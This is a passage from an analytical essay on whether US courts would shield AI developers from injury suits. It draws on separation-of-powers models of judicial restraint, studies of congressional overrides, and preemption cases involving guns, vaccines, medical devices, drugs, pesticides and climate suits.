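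Where the theory does apply, one of its two predictions about AI is that politicians will hand divisive questions to courts, as the White House wants for copyright. Injury claims were already in the courts, so politicians didn't need to hand them over.

The other prediction is that rulings will become friendlier to the White House as cases move up the federal courts. The early rulings fit, but there are very few of them. Donovan Frank, the trial judge who refused to block Minnesota's law on fake nude images, is a Clinton appointee, and the appeals court that then blocked it has almost no Democratic appointees among its active judges. In the Anthropic dispute, a Biden appointee in San Francisco ruled against the Pentagon, and Gregory Katsas, a Trump appointee, wrote the Washington decision in the Pentagon's favour. The two courts applied different legal provisions, however. The government's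 opponent in that dispute was also a developer, so a judge loyal to Trump would have had reason to rule for xAI and against Anthropic. Developers therefore cannot assume that a court friendly to the president will rule for them.

Developers may do better on appeal regardless of who appointed the judges, because a company facing many suits can settle the ones with damaging facts and appeal those that raise a promising legal question. The government similarly chooses which cases to take to the Supreme Court. If the justices ruled that a federal statute displaced negligence claims against developers, they could end suits like Hadley's in every state at once, but Congress would first have to pass a statute that they could interpret that way.

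## Do judges hold back when Congress could overrule them?

Even judges who share none of the president's views may avoid a ruling that they expect Congress to replace promptly. In strategic judging, judges depart from the ruling they prefer because they expect other institutions to react. If judges do this, Congress could influence who pays for AI injuries without passing a statute. Political scientists have a precise model of how the threat of a statute would affect rulings, but about thirty years of tests have produced conflicting results.

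### A ruling on a line from 0 to 10

In the model scholars call the separation-of-powers game, a court rules, and then Congress and the president can pass an override, a law that replaces the ruling. Brian Marks based an early version, in 1989, on *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that a ban on sex discrimination in federally funded education covered only the particular programme that received the money. Many legislators objected, but Congress did not reverse the ruling until 1988, when it passed a law over President Reagan's veto. Marks showed that a ruling most legislators dislike can stand because the people who must approve a replacement cannot agree on one. In 1990 John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan, and separately Rafael Gely and Pablo Spiller, published versions in which officials or judges anticipate what Congress will do. William Eskridge applied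 the idea to civil rights law a year later.

Suppose every possible rule on liability for AI injuries is a point on a line from 0, where developers never pay, to 10, where they are strictly liable, however careful they were. In this invented example, the president's favourite rule is 2, the House's is 4 and the Senate's is 6. Each prefers whichever of two rules is closer to its own favourite, and a new law needs all three to agree.

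If the courts have settled on 5, no new law can pass. The Senate would refuse anything lower, and the president and the House would refuse anything higher. The same deadlock occurs for every rule from 2 to 6, a range called the gridlock interval.

A rule of 8 lies outside it, and all three would gain by lowering the rule. The Senate wants 6, so it would accept anything between 4 and 8. The House would push for 4, so the two chambers might settle on about 5.

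A court whose judges prefer 8 does better by holding back. If it rules 8, Congress overrides it and the result is 5, three steps from what the judges wanted. If it rules 6, the Senate has its favourite and will not agree to any bill. The ruling then stands, two steps from what the judges wanted.

How far they must hold back depends on who occupies the other positions.

| Illustrative case | President | House | Senate | Gridlock interval | Best ruling for a court that prefers 8 |
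|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| An election moves the House | 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 to 7 | 7 |
| The president becomes more pro-developer | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 to 6 | 6 |
| The filibuster moves the decisive senator | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 to 7 | 7 |

If the House moves to 7, it will block any attempt to go lower, so the court can safely rule 7. If the president moves from 2 to 0, the court's limit doesn't change, because it depends only on whichever of the House, Senate and president is closest to the court.

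In this model, a president's position matters more to judges who agree with him. A pro-developer president does little to restrain judges who favour injured people, but his veto can protect judges who favour developers. At the starting point, a court that wants 0 has to stop at 2, because all three would vote to raise anything lower. If the president were at 0, his veto would protect a ruling of 0.

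A single number for the Senate is a simplification. Most bills need 60 votes, so whether a bill cutting liability passes depends on the senator who is sixtieth most willing to cut it. That senator might be at 7 even if the middle senator is at 6, as in the last row. The president's number matters unless a bill's supporters have two-thirds of each chamber. If two-thirds of both wanted a rule of at least 3, they could raise a rule of 2 over his veto, and the interval would start at 3.

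The model also assumes that judges know where everyone stands, that passing a law takes no time or effort, and that the whole dispute can be placed on a single line. The last assumption fits AI liability badly, since legislators also disagree about how to divide liability between developer and deployer. The time and effort of legislating probably matter more. Congress has a crowded calendar, so it may leave a ruling somewhat outside the interval in place.

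The most doubtful assumption is that judges care only about where the rule ends up. A judge who believes that the law requires 8, and that her job is to say so, will rule 8 and leave any change to Congress.

If judges always avoided rulings that Congress would override, Congress would never need to override one. A lack of overrides could therefore mean that judges are holding back or that Congress is too divided to act. Researchers have to look at the rulings to tell which.

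### Testing whether the justices retreat

In *Separation-of-Powers Games in the Positive Theory of Congress and Courts* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Segal examined Supreme Court justices' votes in statutory cases from 1947 to 1992. Some of his tests showed signs of strategic voting, but most suggested that the justices simply voted for the outcome they preferred. Lee Epstein, who has long argued the opposite, wrote in a review for Jotwell that Segal found the legislative process almost never stops the justices from voting sincerely. The model would predict this if the gridlock interval were usually wide enough to contain the Court's own preference.

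Bergara, Richman and Spiller reanalyzed Segal's data in 2003 with a different statistical method and concluded that the justices did adjust to Congress and the president. The same votes support both answers, and the result depends heavily on how researchers measure what justices and legislators want.

Anna Harvey and Barry Friedman (2006) studied constitutional cases, tracking whether and when the Supreme Court struck down each federal statute enacted between 1987 and 2001. The justices were less likely to strike down a law when Congress was in a position to constrain them. For instance, the conservative Court under Chief Justice William Rehnquist struck down more federal laws after Republicans won Congress in 1994, according to Hall and Ura.

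Starting from statutes instead of cases fixes a serious flaw in earlier studies. The Court receives more than 8,000 petitions a year and usually hears fewer than 100. If the justices avoid conflict with Congress by declining cases, a study of decided cases will miss the restraint. A study of petitions may miss it too, because litigants who expect to lose may not file. A 2010 study by Ryan Owens found no sign of congressional or presidential influence in 542 petitions the justices had discussed, but the cases that would show it may never have reached that stage. Harvey and Friedman's 2009 follow-up found that the Court was also less likely to hear a challenge to a statute, especially a landmark one, when Congress constrained it.

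Tom Clark's *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy* (2009) proposes a different reason for restraint. Clark interviewed three Supreme Court justices and ten former law clerks, and concluded that justices worry less about any one override than about losing public support, because they rely on other people to carry out their rulings. One justice told him that when public interest is high, "we have to be careful not to reach too far". Most bills attacking the Court, such as proposals to strip it of jurisdiction, never get a committee hearing, so justices have little reason to fear that they will pass. Clark argues that justices treat these bills as evidence of public opinion.

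Legislators who dislike the Court's policies have a motive to exaggerate public opposition to it. In Clark's model, if misrepresenting public opinion would hurt them more with voters than a more cautious Court would help them on policy, they attack only when the public is hostile. Otherwise they sometimes bluff. Let *p* be the justices' initial estimate of the chance that the public would reject a bold ruling. If *p* is more than half, legislators can attack whatever the public thinks, and the justices will always hold back. If *p* is half or less, legislators always attack when the public is hostile and bluff with probability *p*/(1 − *p*) when it is not.

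If *p* is 20 percent, for example, the bluffing rate is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. Genuine attacks then occur 20 percent of the time, and bluffs occur in a quarter of the remaining 80 percent, which is also 20 percent of the time. Half of all attacks are genuine, so the justices have as much reason to hold back as to press on, and in Clark's solution they sometimes hold back.

Clark tested whether the Supreme Court holds back, using every bill to curb it introduced from 1877 to 2006. The Court struck down fewer federal laws in the year after such bills became more common. It struck down 284 over the whole period, and his estimates imply that it would have struck down another 143 without the bills. I would not rely on the exact figure, since it is a hypothetical estimate and the Court strikes down only about two laws a year. The effect stayed in the same direction when the method was changed in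 several ways, although it was statistically weak in one version that covered only 32 years.

The attacks had a clear effect when the same party held Congress and a majority of the Court, but no clear effect when different parties held them. That fits the idea that attacks affect judges by giving them new information, because criticism from an ally is harder to dismiss as a bluff. By the same reasoning, judges would learn little from a White House complaint about a ruling against an AI developer, since they already know what the White House wants. They would learn more from support for a limited preemption bill by a Democrat such as Lori Trahan.

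Segal returned to the subject in *Congress, the Supreme Court, and Judicial Review* (Segal, Westerland and Lindquist 2011), which compared two explanations for restraint in constitutional cases. Under the first, the justices move away from their preferences to avoid being overruled. Under the second, they strike down fewer laws when Congress is hostile, to protect the Court from attacks on its powers. The study found no sign that the justices considered the chance of an override, but they were more restrained when they were ideologically distant from Congress. Epstein called it "downright delicious" that Segal, the leading sceptic, had produced systematic evidence that Congress constrains the Court.

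### Why the answers conflict

Researchers cannot observe what a justice privately wants, so they usually infer it from past votes. But if justices vote strategically, those votes already reflect the restraint researchers are trying to detect. Party labels avoid this problem but are cruder. Clark used them because finer scores for justices exist only for recent decades, though his main results held when he repeated the analysis with such scores. Researchers must also decide which legislators count. A model based on the middle member of each chamber gives a narrower gridlock interval than one that includes the filibuster, so the same ruling can look like a concession to Congress in one study and a free choice in another.

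The evidence that judges hold back is stronger in constitutional cases, although in theory they should hold back most when they interpret statutes. Richard Hasen, a law professor, explained on SCOTUSblog that an ordinary act of Congress can reverse a statutory ruling, whereas undoing a constitutional one takes an amendment or a convention. In both of Segal's studies, the justices do not seem especially worried about overrides in either kind of case. Instead, they seem to fear retaliation against the Court itself, which Congress has more reason to consider after a constitutional clash.

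Congress can also respond to constitutional rulings more easily than the formal requirements suggest. Blackstone's *An Analysis of Policy-Based Congressional Responses* describes how Congress regularly uses ordinary legislation to modify the effects of such rulings. The Rehnquist Court struck down 41 federal laws, and Congress responded with an override for 12 of them (29 percent), according to Emenaker's *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides*, as reported in Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?* Studies of statutory rulings typically find override rates below 10 percent.

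Clark's result and the 2011 study also seem to disagree about whom the justices fear. Clark found that attacks from allies had the clearest effect, whereas the 2011 study found that the justices retreated when Congress was ideologically far from them. Both could be true, because a hostile Congress can damage the Court whether or not anyone has introduced a bill, while the justices learn more from a bill when it comes from an ally. But this is a guess that neither study tested.

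The distinction that matters most for AI liability is between rulings that other judges carry out and rulings that depend on officials outside the courts. In *The Semiconstrained Court* (2014), Matthew Hall calls the first kind vertical and the second lateral. A ruling about school prayer is lateral because it needs teachers and school boards to comply. Rulings on criminal law and civil liability are vertical. Hall found that outside pressure influenced the Supreme Court most in important lateral cases. In his 2015 summary, *The Supreme Court is constrained by public opinion*, he described the Court as "relatively independent" on civil liability.

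Suppose Paul Hadley, the hypothetical kidney patient, wins a judgment against the pharmacy chain whose chatbot recommended ibuprofen. If the chain refuses to pay, he can ask the court to seize its assets, and no governor or federal agency has to agree. Hall studied the Supreme Court, and an Oregon trial judge faces different pressures, but his explanation for the justices' independence applies at least as well to her. Her more immediate concern is the appeals court. Earlier work that Hall and Ura cite found that federal trial judges anticipate how appeals judges will rule, and that appeals judges do the same with the Supreme Court.

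### How often Congress actually overrides the Court

The claim that Congress replaces rulings it dislikes has reasonable support. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* (Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford, 2014) found that between 1946 and 1990 Congress was more likely to override a decision the further the decision was from the views of the legislators whose votes were decisive. But the threat of an override has to be credible to restrain judges, and Congress now overrides decisions much less often.

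Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, found 286 overrides of 275 decisions. Overrides peaked in the 1990s, when four successive Congresses overrode a total of 86 decisions. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 overrode twelve, mostly rulings that had made it harder for workers to prove discrimination. The number fell sharply after 1998, but every Congress up to 2011 still overrode at least three decisions.

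Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, dated the collapse earlier. He counted about 12 congressional overrides per two-year term from 1975 to 1990 and 2.8 from 2001 to 2012, according to figures reproduced by the Constitutional Accountability Center. Hasen relied on committee reports that mention the ruling. Christiansen and Eskridge also searched a legal database for rulings that later courts treated as superseded, which is why they found so many more overrides in the 1990s. Critics objected that this method picks up laws that legislators never meant as a response to the Court. This objection matters here because judges can fear only overrides that legislators would pass on purpose.

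The two sides disagree more about the cause. Hasen blames polarisation, which leaves fewer legislators willing to vote with the other party. Christiansen and Eskridge reply that polarisation was already rising in the 1990s, when overrides peaked. They suspect that impeaching President Bill Clinton exhausted the House Judiciary Committee, although their own data on committee activity gave this little support. According to SCOTUSblog, they expected overrides to recover eventually, but said that failure to override *Vance v. Ball State* (2013), which had narrowed protection against harassment at work, within the decade would suggest a lasting decline. Congress did not override it in that time. In January 2026, Duncan Hosie was still arguing that polarisation had weakened Congress and emboldened the Court, in a passage quoted by Political Wire.

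Divided government alone does not explain the decline in overrides. For six of the eight peak years, the president faced a Congress controlled by the other party. Christiansen and Eskridge partly credit the peak to George H. W. Bush and Clinton, who were willing to make deals with their opponents on large bills. A Republican president and a Democratic Congress could therefore agree on an override after January, but only through a bargain both wanted.

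Christiansen and Eskridge found that Congress was much more likely to override a Supreme Court decision when the Court had rejected a federal agency's reading of the law. The Justice Department or another agency took a noticeable part in 70 percent of the overrides, and Congress sided with it in three-quarters of those. A president's lawyers may therefore have more influence helping to draft a statute than filing a brief, provided Congress is ready to legislate.

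### Why preemption is the override that counts

These totals cover rulings that interpret federal statutes. Christiansen and Eskridge deliberately left out common-law rulings, and Hadley's claim rests on Oregon's common law. If Oregon's highest court decided that a developer must test its chatbot on patients with kidney disease, Congress could not amend Oregon law to correct the decision, as it can amend a federal statute that a court has misread. It would have to pass a statute preempting Oregon law. Oregon's legislature could change the rule more easily, so a strategic judge on that court would consider the legislature's likely reaction before Congress's.

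Congress has reversed court-made injury rules before. In 1946 the Supreme Court adopted a form of strict liability that let longshoremen sue a shipowner when a ship was unseaworthy, even if the owner had not been careless. Congress abolished that claim 26 years later, in 1972, and limited longshoremen to suing shipowners for negligence. This moved the rule down the line from 0 to 10, but in exchange Congress gave workers something they wanted by raising the compensation that their employers had to pay regardless of fault. Congress has also enacted several statutes that shield a whole industry from claims.

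A similar law for AI would need 60 votes in the Senate. Once Democrats take control in January, at least eleven senators from their side would have to join every Republican to cut off claims like Hadley's, and some Republicans, including Josh Hawley, want to make such claims easier. The decisive senator in the model therefore probably favors much more liability than the White House does. A judge deciding a federal question, such as how far a preemption clause reaches, has little reason to soften a ruling against a developer for fear that Congress would overrule it.

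Judges who rule for developers are also fairly unlikely to be overruled. A Democratic Congress might want to reverse their rulings, but Trump could veto the bill. The gridlock interval on AI liability therefore probably extends far in both directions, which leaves judges free to follow precedent or their own views.

The bills now before Congress threaten injury claims even less than this arithmetic suggests, because most of their sponsors have left common-law claims alone. Judges would have reason to worry if a bill that expressly displaced negligence and product liability claims against developers drew support from both parties in the Senate. A very large verdict against a developer could lead to such a bill.

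## What happened when Washington took an industry's side before?

Like AI developers, makers of guns, vaccines, cars, drugs and weedkiller have faced injury suits while the federal government favoured them. Their results in court were very different, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether Washington's preference took the form of a statute, a binding regulation or product approval, or only officials' statements.

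### Guns: immunity with an exception

In 1998 New Orleans and Chicago sued gun makers over the costs of gun violence, and more than thirty other cities and counties followed. Many of these governments accused the makers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to criminals. Some judges dismissed the suits under ordinary tort law, others let them continue, and the industry asked Congress for help.

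Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005, with 65 votes in the Senate. It bars suits against gun makers and sellers over harm caused by someone else's criminal misuse of a gun, and it required judges to dismiss suits already under way. Courts mostly complied. The federal appeals court in New York ended New York City's suit in 2008. A year later, the appeals court for the western states ended a suit against Glock by victims of a shooting at a Jewish community centre in Los Angeles. Both courts rejected arguments that the act was unconstitutional.

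The act's exceptions let people sue over many injuries from defective guns, and over harm that results when a company knowingly breaks a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. Families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used the second exception to sue Remington, which made the killer's rifle. They argued that Remington had promoted the rifle for military-style attacks, in breach of Connecticut's law on unfair trade practices. Connecticut's supreme court let that claim proceed in 2019, by four votes to three. In 2022 the insurers of Remington, which was by then bankrupt, agreed to pay $73 million, so no jury decided whether the company's advertising had contributed to the shooting.

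Mexico relied on the same exception when it sued Smith & Wesson and other American companies, alleging that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who supplied Mexican cartels. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the act barred the suit. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had plausibly alleged that the companies knew some dealers were breaking the law, but not that the companies had taken part in the crimes.

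The White House's request that states not penalise AI developers for a third party's crimes has much the same aim as the gun act. If Congress enacted a similar law, people harmed by a criminal's use of a model would probably lose their claims against the developer, unless the law included an exception like the one the Sandy Hook families used.

### Vaccines: immunity with a fund

In the early 1980s, parents began suing the makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, saying it had caused seizures and brain damage. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making it. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. Injured people must file a claim with a special federal court before they can sue a manufacturer. The court pays from a fund financed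 by a tax on each dose. Claimants don't have to prove fault, but compensation for pain and suffering is capped at $250,000.

Someone who rejects the result can still sue the manufacturer, though the act excludes liability for side effects that were "unavoidable" in a vaccine that was properly made and carried proper warnings. The parents of Hannah Bruesewitz, who had seizures as a baby after her vaccination, argued that her injury was avoidable because the company could have sold a safer vaccine. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–2 and held that the act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. The Obama administration had supported the manufacturer.

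Congress gave people injured by vaccines something in return for the claims it took away, as it had for longshoremen in 1972. A court can't set up a compensation fund, so a preemption ruling gives an AI developer the vaccine makers' protection without giving the injured person anything.

### Airbags and seat belts

Congress also leaves the details of some statutes to an agency, and courts then have to decide how much state law the agency's rules displace. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and argued that the car should have had a driver's airbag. The Transportation Department had required carmakers to put airbags or other automatic restraints in only a tenth of that year's cars.

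Although the car-safety statute preserves common-law liability, the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Honda. Justice Stephen Breyer concluded that the department had deliberately chosen a mix of devices, introduced gradually, because it feared drivers who disliked airbags would disable them and wanted companies to develop better ones. A jury that required airbags in every car would have defeated that plan. Breyer gave some weight to the Clinton administration's explanation of the regulation's purpose.

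*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) involved a later version of the same regulation. It let carmakers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for some rear seats, and Thanh Williamson died wearing a lap belt in a minivan. Mazda argued that a jury couldn't take away a choice the regulation gave. All eight participating justices disagreed, again in an opinion by Breyer. The department had thought shoulder belts were safer and had not required them in those seats mainly because of the cost. The Court reasoned that states can still require a safety feature that the federal government decided was too expensive to require everywhere. The Obama administration had told the Court that the regulation did not block the suit.

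The Court agreed with the executive branch in both cases, ruling once for the carmaker and once for the victim's family. In both, the government was explaining a binding regulation it had adopted for reasons on the public record. The White House has no comparable regulation on chatbots to explain.

### A catheter, a nausea drug and a preamble

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved that model after a long review, and the company could hardly change it without permission. A 1976 statute forbids states to impose any safety requirement on a medical device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that the approval created federal requirements and that a jury verdict against the approved design would impose a different state requirement.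 Patients can still sue when a company broke the federal rules. They can often sue over devices that reached the market through a lighter review based on similarity to an older device, as the Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Most devices that use AI went through the lighter review.

The FDA had opposed preemption in *Lohr* but supported it in *Riegel*. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court did not need the agency's view because the statute was clear. If the Court had needed it, he added, the change of position might have reduced its weight.

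A year later, the Court heard a case in which the defendant relied mostly on the government's view. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine. A clinician injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, quickly, intending it to enter a vein. Some of it entered an artery, gangrene set in, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label warned of this danger but did not tell clinicians to use a drip instead of the quick injection. A jury awarded her about $7 million, and the manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that the FDA's approval of the label preempted her claim.

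In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Levine, the patient. Justice John Paul Stevens first considered what Congress had intended. Congress had regulated drugs for 70 years, knowing that patients sued under state law, but had never enacted a clause displacing those suits for prescription drugs. It had enacted one for medical devices in 1976, which suggested that the omission for drugs was deliberate.

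Stevens then rejected Wyeth's claim that it could not obey both state and federal law. An FDA regulation lets a manufacturer strengthen a warning while it waits for approval. The FDA could have rejected the change, but Wyeth had no clear evidence that it would have.

Wyeth also argued that letting a jury second-guess the FDA would obstruct federal policy, because the agency had already balanced the drug's risks and benefits. Wyeth's best support was the preamble to a 2006 regulation on drug labels, where the FDA declared that its approval of a label set both a minimum and a maximum, and so preempted contrary state law. A preamble explains a regulation but is not part of it, so it lacks the force of law. Stevens applied the *Skidmore* test, under which an agency's informal views carry only as much weight as they are persuasive, and gave three reasons why the preamble deserved none.

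- When the FDA proposed the regulation in 2000, it said that the rule would not preempt state law. It announced the opposite in the final version, so states never had a chance to comment.
- The claim conflicted with the evidence of what Congress had intended.
- The FDA had long treated state suits as a useful addition to its own work, and it did not explain how they had suddenly become a problem.

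The Bush administration's brief repeated the preamble's position, and Stevens gave it no weight either. He said *Geier* was different because the Transportation Department had adopted a specific regulation after public debate and had explained its aims consistently.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought *Geier* should have decided the case. The FDA had known about the risk of gangrene for decades and approved the label anyway, and he did not think a jury should be able to overrule the agency. The disagreement was partly factual, since the trial judge had found no sign that the FDA had given more than passing attention to the choice between a push and a drip.

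Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, described the strategy before it failed. Her *Preemption by Preamble* (2007) showed that several agencies under President George W. Bush had begun to claim in preambles that their rules displaced state injury law. A year later, her *Products Liability Preemption* argued that agencies' positions explained the Supreme Court's rulings on defective products better than the Court's stated doctrines did. Sharkey wants judges to ask whether the agency really examined the risk in the lawsuit and has evidence that a single national rule is needed, rather than simply obey the agency. The FDA's thin record on injection methods would fail that test. So would an official's statement that lawsuits threaten American leadership in AI, unless an agency had studied the particular danger.

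Presidents can also easily undo such claims. In May 2009 President Obama told agencies to stop putting preemption statements in preambles unless the regulation itself contained them, and in 2011 the FDA conceded that its 2006 statement lacked a sufficient legal basis. In *Inside Agency Preemption* (2012), Sharkey reported that agencies had complied unevenly with an older order to consult states before displacing their law.

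In a later case, Gladys Mensing developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug and sued over its label. The Obama administration supported her, arguing that federal labeling rules did not block her claim, but in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Court ruled five to four for the manufacturers. Those rules require a generic drug's label to match the brand-name one, so the makers could not strengthen it on their own, and Mensing's claim failed where Levine's had succeeded.

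### Roundup: an approved label and three reversals

The closest recent parallel to the White House's support for AI developers is a case about the weedkiller Roundup, which ended in a victory for industry. John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued its maker, Monsanto, in a Missouri state court, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, is not likely to cause cancer, but a research agency of the World Health Organization classified it as a probable carcinogen in 2015.

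The government's view of such suits has changed with the president. Under Clinton, it told the Supreme Court that federal pesticide law did not preempt claims over missing warnings, and under George W. Bush it told the Court the opposite, according to Ebner in *Justices Should Give Feds' Roundup Amicus Little Weight*. Bush's lawyers backed the manufacturer in *Bates v. Dow* (2005), but the Court rejected most of the manufacturer's argument. The first Trump administration supported Monsanto in an appeals court in December 2019, and Biden's Solicitor General took the opposite side in May 2022, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2022), which sympathises with industry. The government returned to Monsanto's side in December 2025, which its lawyers attributed, in a brief in *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2025), to a new appeals court ruling in Monsanto's favour and "the change in Administration".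 In a footnote to its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* (2026), the Department of Justice admits that the government "has been inconsistent".

Monsanto won *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* in the Supreme Court by seven votes to two on June 25, 2026. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that Monsanto had to use the label the EPA had approved, which had no cancer warning, and that the Missouri jury had in effect demanded a different one. He called *Riegel*, an earlier case on medical devices, "dispositive" because the medical device statute has a nearly identical clause.

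Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, replied that the EPA's approval was only evidence that a label was adequate. The statute forbids selling a pesticide without the necessary warnings, and registration with the EPA is no defence to breaking that rule. In 2000 the EPA had penalised Monsanto over an approved label because the label did not warn that the product could leak onto the user. On Jackson's reading of the statute, Missouri was enforcing the same duty as federal law, and most lower courts had read it the same way.

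Kavanaugh used the government's brief mainly as a source on how the EPA handles labels, and he relied on the government lawyer's assurance that the agency does not prosecute companies for using an approved label. But he based the legal conclusion on the statute and *Riegel*. Loyalty to Trump doesn't seem to explain the votes, since Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan joined the majority and Gorsuch, a Trump appointee, dissented.

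The government may have had more influence over when the justices took up the question. They asked for its view in an earlier Roundup case, and in 2022 they refused to hear Monsanto's appeal after the government advised against it. They took Durnell's case after the government advised them to. That fits Black and Owens's finding that the Solicitor General influences which cases the Court hears. But the appeals courts had come to disagree in the meantime, which is a common reason for the Court to take a case.

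The victory covers warnings on the label and leaves other claims open. The government accepted in its brief that rules on a product's design are not preempted, and Kavanaugh noted that a state could ban a pesticide outright. About 65,000 suits were pending in state courts and 4,000 in federal courts when Michael Herz assessed the ruling in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). Monsanto had already paid about $11 billion to settle more than 100,000 others. Herz thinks the ruling greatly strengthened Monsanto's bargaining position but shows little about preemption in general. Two members of Congress, one from each party, immediately introduced a bill to reverse the ruling. Herz gave the bill no chance, which is what the override model would predict when Congress is divided.

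If Congress gave a federal agency the job of approving AI models' safety warnings and copied the pesticide clause, Paul Hadley, the kidney patient who followed a chatbot's advice, could probably no longer argue that the pharmacy's app should have carried a warning. He could still argue that the model was badly designed. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but wrote separately to question whether an agency's action can preempt state law at all, so developers could not be sure of his vote in a case that depended on a regulation.

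### Climate suits, with no preemption clause to cite

*Suncor v. Boulder County* is a harder test for industry. The city and county of Boulder sued Suncor and Exxon Mobil in a Colorado court for the costs of climate change under state laws, including those on nuisance and consumer protection. The companies say that federal law bars such claims because greenhouse gases cross state and national borders. No statute expressly bars them. In 2025, Colorado's supreme court voted five to two to let the case proceed, as Reichmann reported for Courthouse News.

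The Trump administration has strongly backed the companies. In September 2025 it told the justices, in a brief they had not requested, that the Clean Air Act preempts Boulder's claims. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority* calls an uninvited brief at that stage "very unusual". House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and others also filed a brief, according to SCOTUSblog, although the House could have passed a bill. Then in February 2026 the EPA rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, as Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* explains. The rescission makes the government's position awkward, because it is withdrawing from a field that it says federal law occupies. Its lawyers can answer that a statute may displace state law whether or not the agency uses it.

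The justices heard the case on October 5 and asked tough questions about the suit's future (Thakore and Kim (2026), in *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*). They had not ruled by early December. Their decision could settle whether more than two dozen similar suits go ahead (Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*).

The case might also settle nothing. The justices asked both sides whether the Court has jurisdiction. Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies' Appeal* (2026) sets out one difficulty, which is that the Court can normally review only a state court's final judgment. Colorado's ruling only let the suit continue. Alito is not taking part, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, so a four-to-four tie is possible,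 and it would leave the Colorado ruling in place.

AI developers have good reason to follow this case because, like the oil companies, they sell something whose effects cross borders and want protection that Congress has not enacted. A broad ruling for Suncor would give them their best precedent for preemption without a preemption statute.

### How far the pattern goes

| Industry | Form of Washington's preference | What courts did | What injured people could still claim |
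|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Statute, 2005 | Dismissed most suits; Supreme Court ruled 9–0 against Mexico, 2025 | Many defects; knowing breaches of sales or marketing law |
| Vaccines | Statute, 1986 | Barred design claims, 6–2, 2011 | Payment from the fund; manufacturing and some warning claims |
| Medical devices | Statute plus FDA approval | Barred claims, 8–1, 2008 | Breaches of federal rules; many devices with lighter review |
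| Pesticides | Statute plus EPA-approved label | Barred label claims, 7–2, 2026 | Design claims |
| Cars without airbags | Regulation | Barred the claim, 5–4, 2000 | Claims that don't conflict with a federal plan |
| Cars with lap belts | Regulation that the government said did not preempt | Allowed the claim, 8–0, 2011 | The whole claim |
| Brand-name drugs | Preamble and brief | Allowed the claim, 6–3, 2009 | Warning claims, unless the FDA would clearly have refused the change |
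| Generic drugs | Labelling rules, though the government backed the patient | Barred warning claims, 5–4, 2011 | Very little over the label |
| Oil and gas | Brief citing the Clean Air Act | Colorado allowed the suit, 5–2; Supreme Court ruling pending | Everything, for now |

In each of these cases that industry won, it could rely on a statute or a binding regulation. The government's stated view, without either, failed in *Wyeth* and has yet to succeed in *Suncor*. The statutes also tended to leave injured people some recourse, because Congress had to bargain over the wording. These cases suggest that White House support alone would do little for the developer in Hadley's suit. Neither the pharmacy's chatbot nor its warnings have federal approval, so his claim looks more like Levine's than Durnell's.

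The government's record as an adviser is less impressive than its wins suggest. Counting *Lohr* and *Bates*, it took a side in nine of the Supreme Court cases described here, and its side won six. It won four of the six cases in which it backed the company and two of the three in which it backed the injured person. The two rates are the same, though with so few cases that may be a coincidence.

These examples cannot prove that the form of the preference decides the result, because they are famous cases and the Supreme Court mostly takes disputes that have already divided lower courts. Companies won under all four statutes in the table, but *Lohr* and *Bates* arose under two of the same statutes and went mostly against the manufacturers. Even without those two cases, four wins would be weak evidence. If courts sided with industry under such statutes only 60 percent of the time, companies would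 still win four cases in a row about 13 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

The form of a preference also depends on circumstances that may influence courts directly. Congress passed the vaccine act when manufacturers were leaving the market, and judges may have found the same facts persuasive. Courts might also have been gentle with an industry that had enough support to get 65 votes in the Senate, even without a statute. To separate the effect of legal protection from the effect of those circumstances, a researcher would need to collect every preemption defence that companies raised over some period, including those that trial judges rejected and nobody appealed, and compare industries with similar political support but different legal protection.

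## What are courts doing with claims that a chatbot caused harm?

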